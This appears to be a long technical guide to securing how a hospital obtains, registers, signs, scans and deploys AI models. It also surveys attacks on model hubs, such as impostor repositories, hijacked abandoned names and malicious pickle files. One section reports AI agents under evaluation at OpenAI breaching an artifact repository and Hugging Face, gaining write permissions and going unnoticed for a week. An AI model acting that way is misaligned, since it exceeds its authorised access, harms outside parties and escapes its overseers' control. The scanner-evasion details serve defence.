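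Coding agents also need their own logins, and the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October reached the GitHub tokens through a tool for running agents. Alder can limit the damage from such a theft by giving each agent a token that can propose changes but cannot approve them or write to the main branch.

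## Who may publish to an internal registry, and what may be deployed from it

An internal registry is an organisation's own store of approved models and packages, with limits on who may publish to it. The hospital can keep Alder's model, or its own fine-tuned version, there until a server loads it. The hospital can then check models in the same place its servers fetch them from. This also concentrates the risk, because an intruder who replaces a model in the registry can reach every server that loads that model.

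### Areas, versions and records

Many people need to read from the registry, but very few need to write to it. Suppose the hospital divides its registry into three areas: quarantine for new downloads, a research area for models that have passed automatic checks, and an approved area for models that staff may use with patients. It could set permissions as follows:

| Account | Quarantine | Research area | Approved area |
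|---|---|---|---|
| Download service | Add files | None | None |
| Researchers | None | Read, and add their own models | Read |
| Training service | None | Read, and add finished models | Read |
| Promotion pipeline | Read | Read and add | Add new versions |
| Servers used with patients | None | None | Read |

No person can write directly to the approved area. Models enter it through a step called promotion, which the hospital can leave to an automated pipeline or assign to two people acting together. A pipeline applies the same conditions every time, but anyone who can change its code can approve any model, so that code needs the same review as training code. Promotion by two people suits a hospital that adopts a few models a year, although both may approve a hash without comparing it with the expected one. The hospital can also have the pipeline run the checks and then wait for two approvals.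 The administrators who set these permissions could still give themselves write access, so changing the permissions should require a second person too.

Nobody should be able to replace the files of an existing version. Many registries follow the standards of the Open Container Initiative (OCI), which identify each package by its digest, or hash. The KitOps project, which makes an open-source tool for packaging models this way, promises that the contents of a published package cannot silently change. This is true when a package is requested by its digest, but people usually use a readable tag such as "triage-approved", and someone with the right permission can often point that tag at different files. The hospital's servers should therefore request packages by digest, or the registry should block anyone from moving a tag.

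Curry and Beanish recommend a storage feature that keeps the old version when someone replaces a file. This gives weaker protection, because a server that requests the file by name still gets the newest version, which may be the attacker's.

The registry also needs an inventory. Each entry should list the model's hash and owner, who approved it and for what use, which other models derive from it, and which servers run it.

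A log should record every upload, promotion, deletion and change of permissions. Default settings may not cover all of these. Curry and Beanish note that Google Cloud logs administrative actions by default but makes data access logs optional. In Google's storage service, the optional logs include writes to files, so a customer who never turns them on may be unable to find out who replaced a model. The hospital should also keep the log where the registry's administrators cannot edit it.

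### An outside model, from request to approval

Suppose a research team wants to use Alder's model to summarise patients' notes. The model goes through these steps:

1. The team files a request that names the publisher, the exact version and the intended use. It also names a member of staff who will be responsible for the model.
2. The download service fetches the files into quarantine, where programs have no access to the internet or to patient data. It must fetch the complete set. IBM's instructions for its Granite models start by downloading the large weight files separately, because Git may leave small placeholders where those files belong.
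3. The pipeline checks the publisher's signature. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking first whether the organisation's policy accepts the signer, then whether the files match, and finally whether any further claims, such as test results, meet the policy.
4. Scanners look for hidden code in the files, and testers examine how the model behaves.
5. The hospital signs the model with its own key. This signature covers the same files as Alder's and sits beside it.
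6. Two people approve the promotion. The pipeline copies the files into the approved area and hashes them again, in case something changed them on the way.

If the publisher has not signed the model, as is common on public hubs, the hospital can only record the hash of the files it received in step 3. It can accept the risk of using an unsigned model for research and still refuse to promote it.

The hospital adds its own signature to show that its staff approved this model. Alder's signature shows only that Alder released it, and Alder may have released dozens that the hospital has never examined. The hospital's signed statement can also limit the approval to a particular use. Verification is simpler too, because the servers need to accept only one signer instead of a list of publishers who use different kinds of keys.

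This makes the hospital's signing key extremely valuable to an attacker. A separate signing service should hold it, and only the promotion pipeline should be able to request a signature. If the key were stored on the registry's own machines, anyone who broke into them could alter a model and sign the altered version.

The coalition also wants registries to check signatures on upload and reject any model that has an invalid signature or includes files not listed in the manifest. This is worth doing for the hospital because one rejected upload is easier to deal with than twenty servers each rejecting the same model.

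### Where the path differs for an in-house model

If the team then fine-tunes Alder's model on the hospital's own notes, the resulting model has no outside publisher, so the evidence of its origin has to come from the hospital's training service.

| Step | Alder's model | The hospital's fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A request for a named version | A training run from reviewed code |
| First account to write to the registry | Download service | Training service |
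| Evidence of origin | Alder's signature | The training service's signed record |
| Tampering to worry about most | An altered copy or an impostor | An insider, or poisoned training data |
| Scans and behaviour tests | Yes | Yes |
| Approval | Two people and the hospital's signature | Two people and the hospital's signature |

Sigstore proposes that the training workflow sign the model under its own identity when training ends. The promotion pipeline can then accept models signed by that workflow and reject any that an engineer signed under a personal login. An insider who can run the approved workflow will still get a genuine signature, which is one reason to require the two approvals as well.

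Models that staff fine-tune themselves still need the scans and tests, because the fine-tuned model inherits any backdoor in Alder's. The coalition advises organisations that build on someone else's model to copy the information they have verified about it into the new model's record. If the hospital's record includes the root hash of Alder's release, as Birch's did, the pipeline can refuse any model whose base the hospital has not approved or has since withdrawn.

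### Refusing a model at deployment

Approval achieves little if a server will load any file someone gives it. The hospital needs a check that runs whenever a server starts and stops the server if the model lacks an accepted signature.

Kubernetes can already make such a check through an admission controller, which examines each request to start a program and can reject it. Usually, the controller evaluates the policy first, and the system downloads the program's container image only if the request passes (Kubernetes, 2023).

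In a small demonstration from Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, the cluster (a group of machines that Kubernetes manages) accepts a signed test image and rewrites the request to name the image's digest, so nobody can swap the image by moving its tag. It blocks an unsigned image and reports which policy was responsible. The sample policy also turns off the requirement that signatures be recorded in Sigstore's public log. An administrator who copies it unchanged will accept signatures that were never logged, and so lose the easiest way to notice a stolen key.

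Like Google's Binary Authorization, this check does not cover a model stored outside the container image. A server typically downloads such a model only after the admission controller has made its decision. At the time of that decision, the controller has only the model's address, and whoever controls the address can change the model it delivers.

### Files that change between the check and the load

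Checking the model straight after the download closes only part of this gap, because the files can change before the server loads them. Suppose the hospital downloads Alder's model to a shared folder at 9:00 and the signature check passes. At 9:20, another program with write access to the folder edits the chat template. The server restarts at 9:30 and loads the altered template, even though the log shows that the check passed.

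The coalition therefore recommends a second check just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. Even a check meant to run at every start can miss restarts. In Kubernetes, a short preparatory program called an init container often downloads the model and could also check its signature. But if the server crashes and restarts by itself, Kubernetes does not run the init container again, so the server reads the same files without a new check.

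The hospital can narrow the gap by giving the server read-only access to the files and keeping other programs out of the folder. A companion program can also recheck the files while the server runs, as one mode of Sigstore's validation tool does. The companion program may find a change only after the server has used the altered file, so it is better at limiting damage than preventing it.

### Delivery times in Kubernetes

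Engineers often resist such checks because they expect them to slow servers down. The best measurements come from a July 2026 study, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. Its author, Georgii Kliukovkin, contributes to KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, and wrote the code for one of the delivery methods the study compares.

Kliukovkin ran the tests and stored the models on one rented cloud machine, so that network delays would not affect the results. The test files were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. They consisted mostly of random data, with a tiny model that could answer a request. The times therefore include delivery but not loading a large language model onto GPUs. Each figure below is the median of five runs with the 140 GB files.

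| Delivery method | First start | Later start on the same machine | Can an admission check cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory program downloads files from storage | 39 minutes | 41 minutes | No |
| Kubernetes fetches an OCI package and attaches it as a read-only volume | 76 minutes | 12 seconds | Yes |
| Kubernetes runs the OCI package as a companion container | 77 minutes | 16 seconds | Yes |
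| Preparatory program fetches an OCI package | Not measured | Not measured | No |

The packaged methods are slow on the first start because Kubernetes writes the package to disk and then unpacks it. It keeps the copy, so later starts take seconds whatever the size of the model. With plain downloads, every start fetches everything again. After two starts, the read-only volume is already slightly faster in total, at about 77 minutes against 79 for plain downloads.

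The methods that allow a check before the server starts are also the faster ones for any model the hospital starts more than once. However, the "yes" in the table applies only if the request names the package by its digest, and today's admission tools need custom configuration to find a model attached as a volume. Kubernetes made such volumes a stable feature only in version 1.36, so older clusters may not support them.

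The exact times will not carry over to other systems. The test machine's disk handled about 131 MB per second, so writing 140 GB once takes nearly 18 minutes. Kliukovkin left out a KServe option that loads models onto machines in advance, which would have improved the results for plain downloads.

Kliukovkin also measured how much time a hash check adds to a plain download. Hashing the 140 GB during the download added less than 0.1%, because the disk was the bottleneck, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

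### A proposed check for downloaded models

Most models that KServe runs still arrive as plain files from storage or a public hub, which admission checks cannot cover. Kliukovkin has proposed checking these files in the preparatory program, the only part of the platform that handles every downloaded byte. An administrator could specify the expected hash, the accepted signer, or both.

Every update changes a model's hash, so a rule that allows only one fixed hash works badly with a hub address that always points to the latest version. A rule about who signed the model keeps working after updates, but an attacker who controls the storage could supply an old signed version or a different model from the same publisher. The proposal therefore adds a check of the model's name and, where possible, its version. Kliukovkin leaves open how a server should recognise that a correctly signed version is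 out of date.

In the strict mode, the server stays off after any failure, even if the signature is missing or the checking program has crashed. A more lenient rule would not stop someone who controls the storage, because they could delete the signature. However, the same attacker can keep the server from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this risk, which is the right choice for most companies. A hospital may depend on the model during a night shift, so it should keep a second approved copy in separate storage.

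In a warning mode, the server also starts when the check fails, but it reports the problem. Kliukovkin intends this mode for organisations that are switching over and stresses that it provides no protection. Only someone with rights over the whole cluster could relax the rule for one team, because otherwise a team in a hurry could turn off its own check.

The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the study appeared. The nearest existing tool is Red Hat's label-based one, introduced in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*. It checks models already in storage that the cluster can reach, but it does not check where KServe downloaded them from and cannot require a fixed hash. Kliukovkin therefore concludes that enforcement on the download path "remains manual".

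### When attackers reach the registry

Attackers target registries because many other systems trust their contents. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found OpenAI's AI agents had flooded RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby programming language, with 2,000 packages in May 2026 and tried to steal access keys. OpenAI says the tasks were benign. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI compromised an internal artifact repository and then part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident that month and gave more detail in a technical report.

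Millions of programs download models from Hugging Face, so after its security incident, users needed to know whether anyone had altered those models. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

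The statement about images and packages is stronger than the one about models, because Hugging Face produces the images and packages itself. It can compare the published files with hashes from the original builds, or build them again, though the disclosure does not explain which method it used. Other people upload the models, so Hugging Face usually has no independent original to compare them with. It can look for changes that do not match a legitimate upload, but this check is reliable only if its records are complete and the intruder did not alter them too.

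Hugging Face later published a fuller and more definite reconstruction. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, and the incident affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. Investigators based this on about 17,600 recovered actions, which would not include any action that left no trace.

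*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the agents had obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to code, build workflows, images or packages that reached users. The evidence indicates that the agents did not publish altered software, but it does not show that the permissions would have prevented them from doing so. Such an investigation also could not show that the public models were safe before the incident, because anyone can upload a harmful one.

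A user who had stored a model's root hash before July, or who could verify the publisher's signature, could check the model for tampering without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. Someone who first downloaded an unsigned model during the intrusion had to rely on the company's account.

An attack can also go unnoticed for days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards. A registry owner may therefore get no warning from the source of an attack and must detect it without one. Hugging Face has since adopted stricter admission controls and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The hospital needs something similar for its approved area, where changes are rare enough for a person to review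 each one.

### What slower access costs researchers

Tighter control slows research. After the July incident, OpenAI introduced strict infrastructure settings "at the cost of research velocity", though it did not say how long the delays were. A researcher who waits a week for a model may well download it to a personal laptop, copy it from a colleague's folder or write code that fetches it from the hub at run time. The hospital then has an unchecked model that is missing from its inventory, which is worse than one that had a lighter review.

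The staff time needed depends mainly on which models the hospital reviews in full. Suppose its researchers try 40 models a month and adopt one, and a full review takes four hours. Reviewing every download would take 160 hours, about one person's working month, while reviewing only the adopted model would take four. The hospital would still need protection against code in the other 39 that runs when someone opens a file, but automatic scans and an isolated research area can provide much of that within minutes.

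The main reason to have a research area is that researchers can work there with public or synthetic data as soon as the automatic checks pass, and the two approvals apply only when a model is about to handle patients' information. The arrangement fails if people use the research area for work with patients. The hospital can prevent this with technical controls that keep patient data out of the research area and block the servers used with patients from reaching the research area or public hubs.

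Urgent cases will still come up, such as replacing a model that Alder has just withdrawn. An exception should name the person who granted it and expire after a few days. If staff request exceptions every week, the normal route is too slow, and the hospital would do better to add reviewers or automate more checks than to refuse the requests.

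## Choosing a source on a public hub: names, accounts and versions

Before the hospital can request Alder's model for its registry, someone has to find the right page on a public hub. On Hugging Face, each model has a two-part name, such as alder/triage-7b. The part before the slash is the account that published the model, and the part after it is a title the account holder chose. Developers write the same name into their programs, which download whatever the hub holds under that name at that moment.

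Account names are unique, but anyone can publish a model called triage-7b under their own account. The hospital can therefore identify who published the files only from the account name before the slash, though this name can be misleading.

| Problem | What the hospital sees | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | a1der/triage-7b, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l | A link to the page from Alder's own website, or Alder's signature |
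| False claim | health-models/triage-7b, described as Alder's official release | A link from Alder's own website, or Alder's signature |
| Stolen account | alder/triage-7b, with files that a thief has replaced | Alder's signature, or the hash of a version the hospital has already reviewed |
| Abandoned name | alder/triage-7b, from a stranger who registered the name after Alder gave it up | Alder's signature, or the hash of a version the hospital has already reviewed |

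PoisonGPT relied on a look-alike name. Following a link from Alder's website protects against this trick because an impostor cannot edit the site. The link does not help if someone has stolen Alder's account or taken over its name, because the address is still correct even though the files have been replaced.

A signature helps in all four cases, as long as the thief cannot also sign as Alder. If Alder signs with an email identity and lets its internet domain lapse, whoever registers the domain next can receive mail at release@alder.example and may be able to sign under that address. If Alder has not signed the model, a first-time user has little protection against a stolen account. The hospital could ask another organisation that downloaded the model earlier for the hash of its copy.

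### Abandoned names in cloud catalogues

When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the name becomes available again. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could exploit this.

If Alder deletes its account, programs that request alder/triage-7b get an error, and their owners notice. A sale is more dangerous. Suppose Birch buys Alder, moves the models to its own account and then deletes Alder's. The hub redirects requests for alder/triage-7b to birch/triage-7b, so every program keeps working and nobody has a reason to update the name. If a stranger then registers "alder" and uploads a model called triage-7b, the redirect stops and the same programs download the stranger's model without any error.

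The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service whose catalogue lets customers run Hugging Face models. They checked each listed model and found several whose publishers no longer had accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the model through Google's catalogue, they gained control of the container that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and Kaggle also listed several models with abandoned names. A customer of these services could therefore run an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face.

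Unit 42 also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under account names that anyone could register. It reports no criminal use of the method, and it gives no figure for the catalogues more precise than "several".

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans its catalogue daily, blocking models whose publisher has disappeared. If the scan looks only for missing accounts, an attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion could still get past it. Unit 42 describes no comparable fix at Microsoft. The hospital can protect itself by searching its code for model names, including those in default settings and example notebooks, and replacing any that redirect to another account.

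### The false OpenAI repository

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The genuine version is at openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes malicious code that researchers found in Open-OSS/privacy-filter on 7 May.

The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The only difference was an instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a password-stealing program. HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, which usually means registering a misspelt name. "Open-OSS" isn't a misspelling of "openai", so a user checking only for misspellings would have missed it. Someone who started from OpenAI's own announcement would have reached the right page.

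In under 18 hours, the repository recorded about 244,000 downloads (nearly four a second) and 667 likes, and rose to first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer considers both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is strong for the likes. All but ten of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns: a first name, a last name and three digits (504 accounts), or an adjective, a noun and four digits (153 accounts).

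HiddenLayer has no such breakdown for the downloads, but an attacker can inflate download counts more easily, because a program can request the same file many times. The number of victims is unknown but probably far below 244,000, since a user also had to run the script on a Windows computer.

Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under that account, uploaded on 24 April, with nearly the same malicious script. Hugging Face removed the false OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

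### The copies of Qwen2

Qwen2 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories, published through seven Hugging Face accounts and disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. Antipov (2026) describes the findings in detail in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*.

The campaign began in September and targeted people who run models on their own servers with the programs Xinference and GPUStack. Developers often make tiny versions of well-known models for testing, so an unfamiliar account name would not have looked odd. The most popular copy, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If the user allowed the repository's code to run, it installed software that mined cryptocurrency on the user's server.

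Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. By 31 October, when Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warned that not every download meant an infected server, and the attacker's earnings suggest that there were probably far fewer infected machines than downloads. The main wallet received about $5,000. If each infected graphics processor earned a dollar a day, that is about 120 processors running for six weeks, though the real rate could be quite different.

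### Popularity, badges and model cards

A hub's download count measures requests for files, so one server that fetches a model at every start can add to the total each time. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, which weakens the title's claim about the number of victims.

Attackers inflate popularity because it attracts real users. The false likes and downloads helped put the imitation of Privacy Filter at the top of a list that developers read. The practice is also common outside AI models. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that led gamers to password-stealing software. According to *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026), the campaign involved hundreds of thousands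 of false stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

Long use is better evidence of safety than a high download count. If many organisations have run the same version of a model for a year, one of them may well have noticed any malicious code in it. They are much less likely to have noticed a backdoor that needs a secret trigger.

A verified badge is useful only if the reader knows what was checked. Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified, which helps against impostors, but neither this mark nor its badge for signed commits protects against a stolen account. In Google's catalogue, a green tick meant Google had checked that a model could run on its service, but a customer could easily have thought Google had checked who published it. Unit 42 found the tick on models whose publishers no longer existed.

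The model card, the page that describes a model, is the weakest of the three as evidence of origin because whoever uploads the files also writes the card. The false Privacy Filter card linked to a real OpenAI document, which proves nothing because anyone can link to OpenAI. A link from OpenAI's website to the model's page is good evidence of origin. Once the hospital has confirmed the account, it can use the card to learn what the model is for and how its developer tested it.

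All of this works poorly for models that well-known laboratories do not publish. The five malicious models in Düzgün's report were "uncensored" versions of open models, with their safety training removed. Laboratories rarely release such versions, so people who want one have to choose among publishers they don't know.

### Pinning one exact version

The hospital can pin a model much as Alder pins its Python packages. Git identifies each saved version of a repository, called a revision, by a hash of its contents and history. A program can request one exact revision of alder/triage-7b instead of the latest version.

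Suppose the hospital reviewed revision 5d20 in March and wrote that identifier into its programs. Later events then affect it as follows:

| What happens after March | Latest version | Revision 5d20 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder corrects a fault in the tokenizer | The hospital gets the correction | The hospital keeps the fault |
| A thief with Alder's login alters the chat template | The hospital gets the altered template | The hospital keeps the reviewed template |
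| Alder deletes its account and a stranger registers the name | The hospital gets the stranger's model | The download fails |
| Alder removes a backdoor that was already there in March | The hospital gets the clean version | The hospital keeps the backdoor |

A failed download is much better than loading a stranger's model, but it can still stop a service. So Unit 42 also recommends scanning and verifying the model, then keeping a copy in storage the organisation controls.

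Pinning a model to one revision gives only partial protection, as two of the models in Düzgün's report show. An account called Mir2k published them with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file. The program did nothing by itself, but on 26 November 2026 the attacker changed the chat templates so that the models prompted users to run a command that unpacked it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that copies from before that date contain the hidden program but not the changed templates. A user who had pinned an earlier revision would have avoided the command but still had the malware on disk.

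Pinning can also be incomplete. As with registry tags, the account holder can move labels such as "main" and "v1.0", so only the full identifier fixes the version. A model's configuration can point to loading code in another repository, and an adapter depends on a separate base model, so the hospital has to pin those too. The hub also controls which files it sends when the hospital requests 5d20, so the hospital should check the files it receives against the hashes from its own review.

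The main drawback is delay. If staff look for new versions on the first of each month, a correction waits about two weeks on average before anyone starts to review it. That is acceptable for a small improvement but much too slow for a security fix. The hospital could instead run a program that checks for new revisions daily and lists which files have changed. A new README needs only a few minutes, while a new template or new loading code needs a proper review.

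Some organisations may prefer to wait a week before adopting a new model, as they might with a software package. For models, they should count the week from the latest revision, because the attacker in the Mir2k case uploaded the files first and made them malicious days later.

### What the hub can do about impostors

Hugging Face could prevent the reuse of abandoned names by never releasing them. Some honest newcomers would then not get the name they wanted, and an organisation that deleted its account by mistake would need help to get it back. These problems are minor compared with sending a stranger's model to programs that trusted the old owner. The hub could also reserve names that closely resemble those of verified organisations, but this would not cover every plausible invented name, such as "Open-OSS".

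Removal is currently the hub's main response, and it can be quick. On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found an account publishing a fake Llama model that stole passwords. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the account returned under a new name five hours later, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. An AI agent had built the malware, so attackers can now replace deleted repositories with very little effort.

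Disabling a model on one hub also doesn't remove copies on other services or copies that people have already downloaded. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five models in Düzgün's report. On the same day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reported that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. The file's hash matched exactly, so it could be identified without downloading the model.

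### Open publication or review before release

A stricter hub would examine each model before anyone could download it. The argument for this is that removing a malicious model later does not protect the people who have already downloaded it, and attackers return faster than researchers can report them. Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not flag qwen2-tiny, but a person who opened the repository would have seen that the supposed model had no weights.

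One argument for open publication is that there are too many models to review. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 546,000 hours, or a year's work for some 320 people, and every later revision would need checking again. Delays would most affect students and small laboratories, who have no reputation for reviewers to judge by. The hub would also have to decide which models are acceptable, which it already struggles to do. Stokel-Walker reports that it hosted more than 6,500 models without safety filters in July 2026. It later removed one marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed.

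Reviewing only the riskiest repositories would take far less work. Siddiq and colleagues found custom loading code in 36,697 repositories, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,100 hours, less than a year's work for four people. This review would have included qwen2-tiny but not Mir2k's models, which needed no such code. Ten minutes is also short enough that a reviewer can easily overlook a well-hidden attack.

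The hub could also keep new accounts off its trending list for their first few weeks. Anyone could still publish immediately, but Hugging Face would no longer promote a stranger's files to thousands of developers within a day. This seems the best first step, because honest publishers would lose only some early attention.

### NVIDIA's planned purchase

NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion but does not own it yet. Huang announced the agreement on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the purchase was still due to close in the first half of 2027.

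The US Justice Department is asking whether NVIDIA's Hugging Face deal would give the company control of a key distribution point for AI and let it harm rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require NVIDIA's chips. But NVIDIA is the hub's largest contributor, with more than 500 models. Under the deal, it would verify its competitors' accounts and rank their models, and if the hub reviewed models before release, NVIDIA could delay theirs.

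Huang lists safety and model evaluation among the things NVIDIA could improve at Hugging Face, but makes no commitment on signing, account verification or abandoned names.

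## Inspecting downloaded files for hidden code

Pinning a revision helps only if the files were safe when the hospital reviewed them. The most urgent check is for code that attacks the machine, because it can run as soon as someone opens a file. (Behaviour hidden in the weights appears only when the model answers, so it needs different tests.) A file's format mostly determines how much it can do when opened.

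### Why opening a pickle file can run code

To save a trained model, a program turns the objects in its memory into bytes, with enough information to rebuild them later. Most formats do this by describing the data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and Python follows them with a small built-in interpreter. When the hospital opens a pickled model, the following happens:

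1. Python reads the instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top.
2. Some instructions put plain values on the stack, such as a number or a list.
3. Others name a function from any Python library on the machine, and Python imports it.
4. A further instruction calls that function with values from the stack and puts the result back.
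5. At the stop instruction, Python gives the top item to the program as the finished model.

A legitimate file uses steps 3 and 4 to call, for example, a function that arranges numbers into a table of weights. But the file's author chooses the function, and Python accepts any function, including ones that run operating system commands. An attacker's code therefore runs with the user's permissions before anyone queries the model. The model may then load and work normally.

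This danger has been publicly known since 2011, but pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle files.

Repositories that contain safer file formats can also contain pickle files. Developers often keep the old pickle version when they add a safetensors version, and people who fine-tune a model sometimes publish their training settings as a pickle file. If the hospital wants only the safetensors weights, it should download those files by name instead of the whole repository.

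### What each format can carry

| What the hospital opens | Code that runs on opening | What else it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Any code the author chose | Altered weights |
| Safetensors weights | None by design | Altered weights; a harmful chat template can come in a separate file |
| GGUF model | None by design | Altered weights, a harmful chat template, extra data after the weights |
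| Loading code from the repository | Any code the author chose, if the user allows it | Instructions to fetch more code |

A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the position and size of each tensor, or block of weights. The standard loader rejects the file if the tensors do not exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker cannot simply add data at the end.

GGUF is less strict. The file has a header, a table of metadata that includes the chat template, a list of tensors, some padding and then the weights. Düzgün explains that llama.cpp and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models locally, read only the parts the header points to, so they ignore anything after the last tensor without warning. Data hidden there cannot run by itself, but another program can extract and run it.

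File formats designed to be safe still depend on the program that reads them. *GGUF Python Reader* describes a 44-byte file whose header declares 100 million entries. The C++ reader limits the sizes a file can declare, but the Python reader did not, so it tried to process the entries and hung. This flaw only stops the program, but other flaws could be more serious, so the hospital should keep its readers up to date.

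Loading code from a model's repository removes most of the benefit of a safe file format. The model's configuration can point to Python files that define its structure. If the user turns on the setting `trust_remote_code`, Hugging Face's transformers library runs those files before it reads any weights, so the user runs a stranger's code even if the weights are in a safetensors file.

### Why lists of forbidden functions keep failing

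A pickle file has to name the functions it will call, so a scanner can read the names without running the file. Picklescan, which JFrog says Hugging Face built with Microsoft, compares the names with a list of dangerous functions, as does ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI. ModelTracer instead opens the file and monitors it for forbidden operations.

A scanner's list of dangerous functions is complete only if it covers every function that can do harm, directly or by calling another function, in every library the victim might have installed. Nobody can write that list, and it would be out of date with the next library release. An attacker needs only one missing function and can test a file against the public scanners before uploading it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes a harmless demonstration in which the company uploaded a file with a dangerous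 function to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners there did not detect it.

A scanner may also read a file differently from Python. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that hid malicious code in deliberately broken pickle files, a technique it named nullifAI. Picklescan could not process the broken files properly, but Python follows instructions as it reads them, so the hidden code still ran. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported that the code opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the machine. The hospital should therefore treat a scan that ends in an error as a failed check.

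Adding more functions to the list causes more false alarms, because many functions have both honest and harmful uses. For example, a standard Python function that fetches a named part of an object is useful to attackers, but the transformers library also uses it in ordinary files of training settings. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) estimates that about 98% of the "unsafe" labels on Hugging Face are wrong. People who see that many false alarms soon stop reading the warnings.

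### Allowed functions and restricted loaders

The alternative is to list the functions that a model may use and refuse everything else. Refusing an unfamiliar function is inconvenient but safe.

Trail of Bits added a list of allowed functions to its tool Fickling in September 2025. Its researchers examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most relied on the same few functions. They allowed a function only if it could not run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further or open another serialized file. In their test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

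The test conditions were favourable. The clean test files and the files used to build the list all came from public Hugging Face repositories, and the researchers made the malicious files by inserting attack code into clean ones. Models from an unusual library would probably have a false alarm rate above 1%.

A restricted loader applies the same idea as the file loads. PyTorch has one called the weights-only unpickler, which has been the default since version 2.6. It allows a short list of functions, mostly PyTorch's own, and stops with an error if the file references any other.

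Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a loader meant to reject fewer benign models. It analyses the source code of the library that made a model to work out which classes and functions a benign model from that library could need, and allows only those. Analysing a library took a median of 14 seconds, and the checks added 1.75% to the median loading time. PickleBall is not yet fully automatic, since Kellas and colleagues first had to edit the source of five of their 16 libraries by hand.

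They compared four tools on 252 clean models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Clean models flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions, found by reading the file | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Forbidden operations, found by opening the file | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only unpickler | One fixed list of allowed functions | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
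| PickleBall | A separate allowed list for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Five of the nine malicious files that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its list. Three loaded more content while running, which a scanner cannot follow if it only reads the file. ModelTracer did worse because it did not count reading and writing files as suspicious.

The restricted loaders missed none of the files, which is encouraging, but the test included only 84. A tool that misses 3% of such files would still have about a one in thirteen chance of catching all 84. Kellas and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might combine several allowed functions to do something harmful, though they knew of no such attack.

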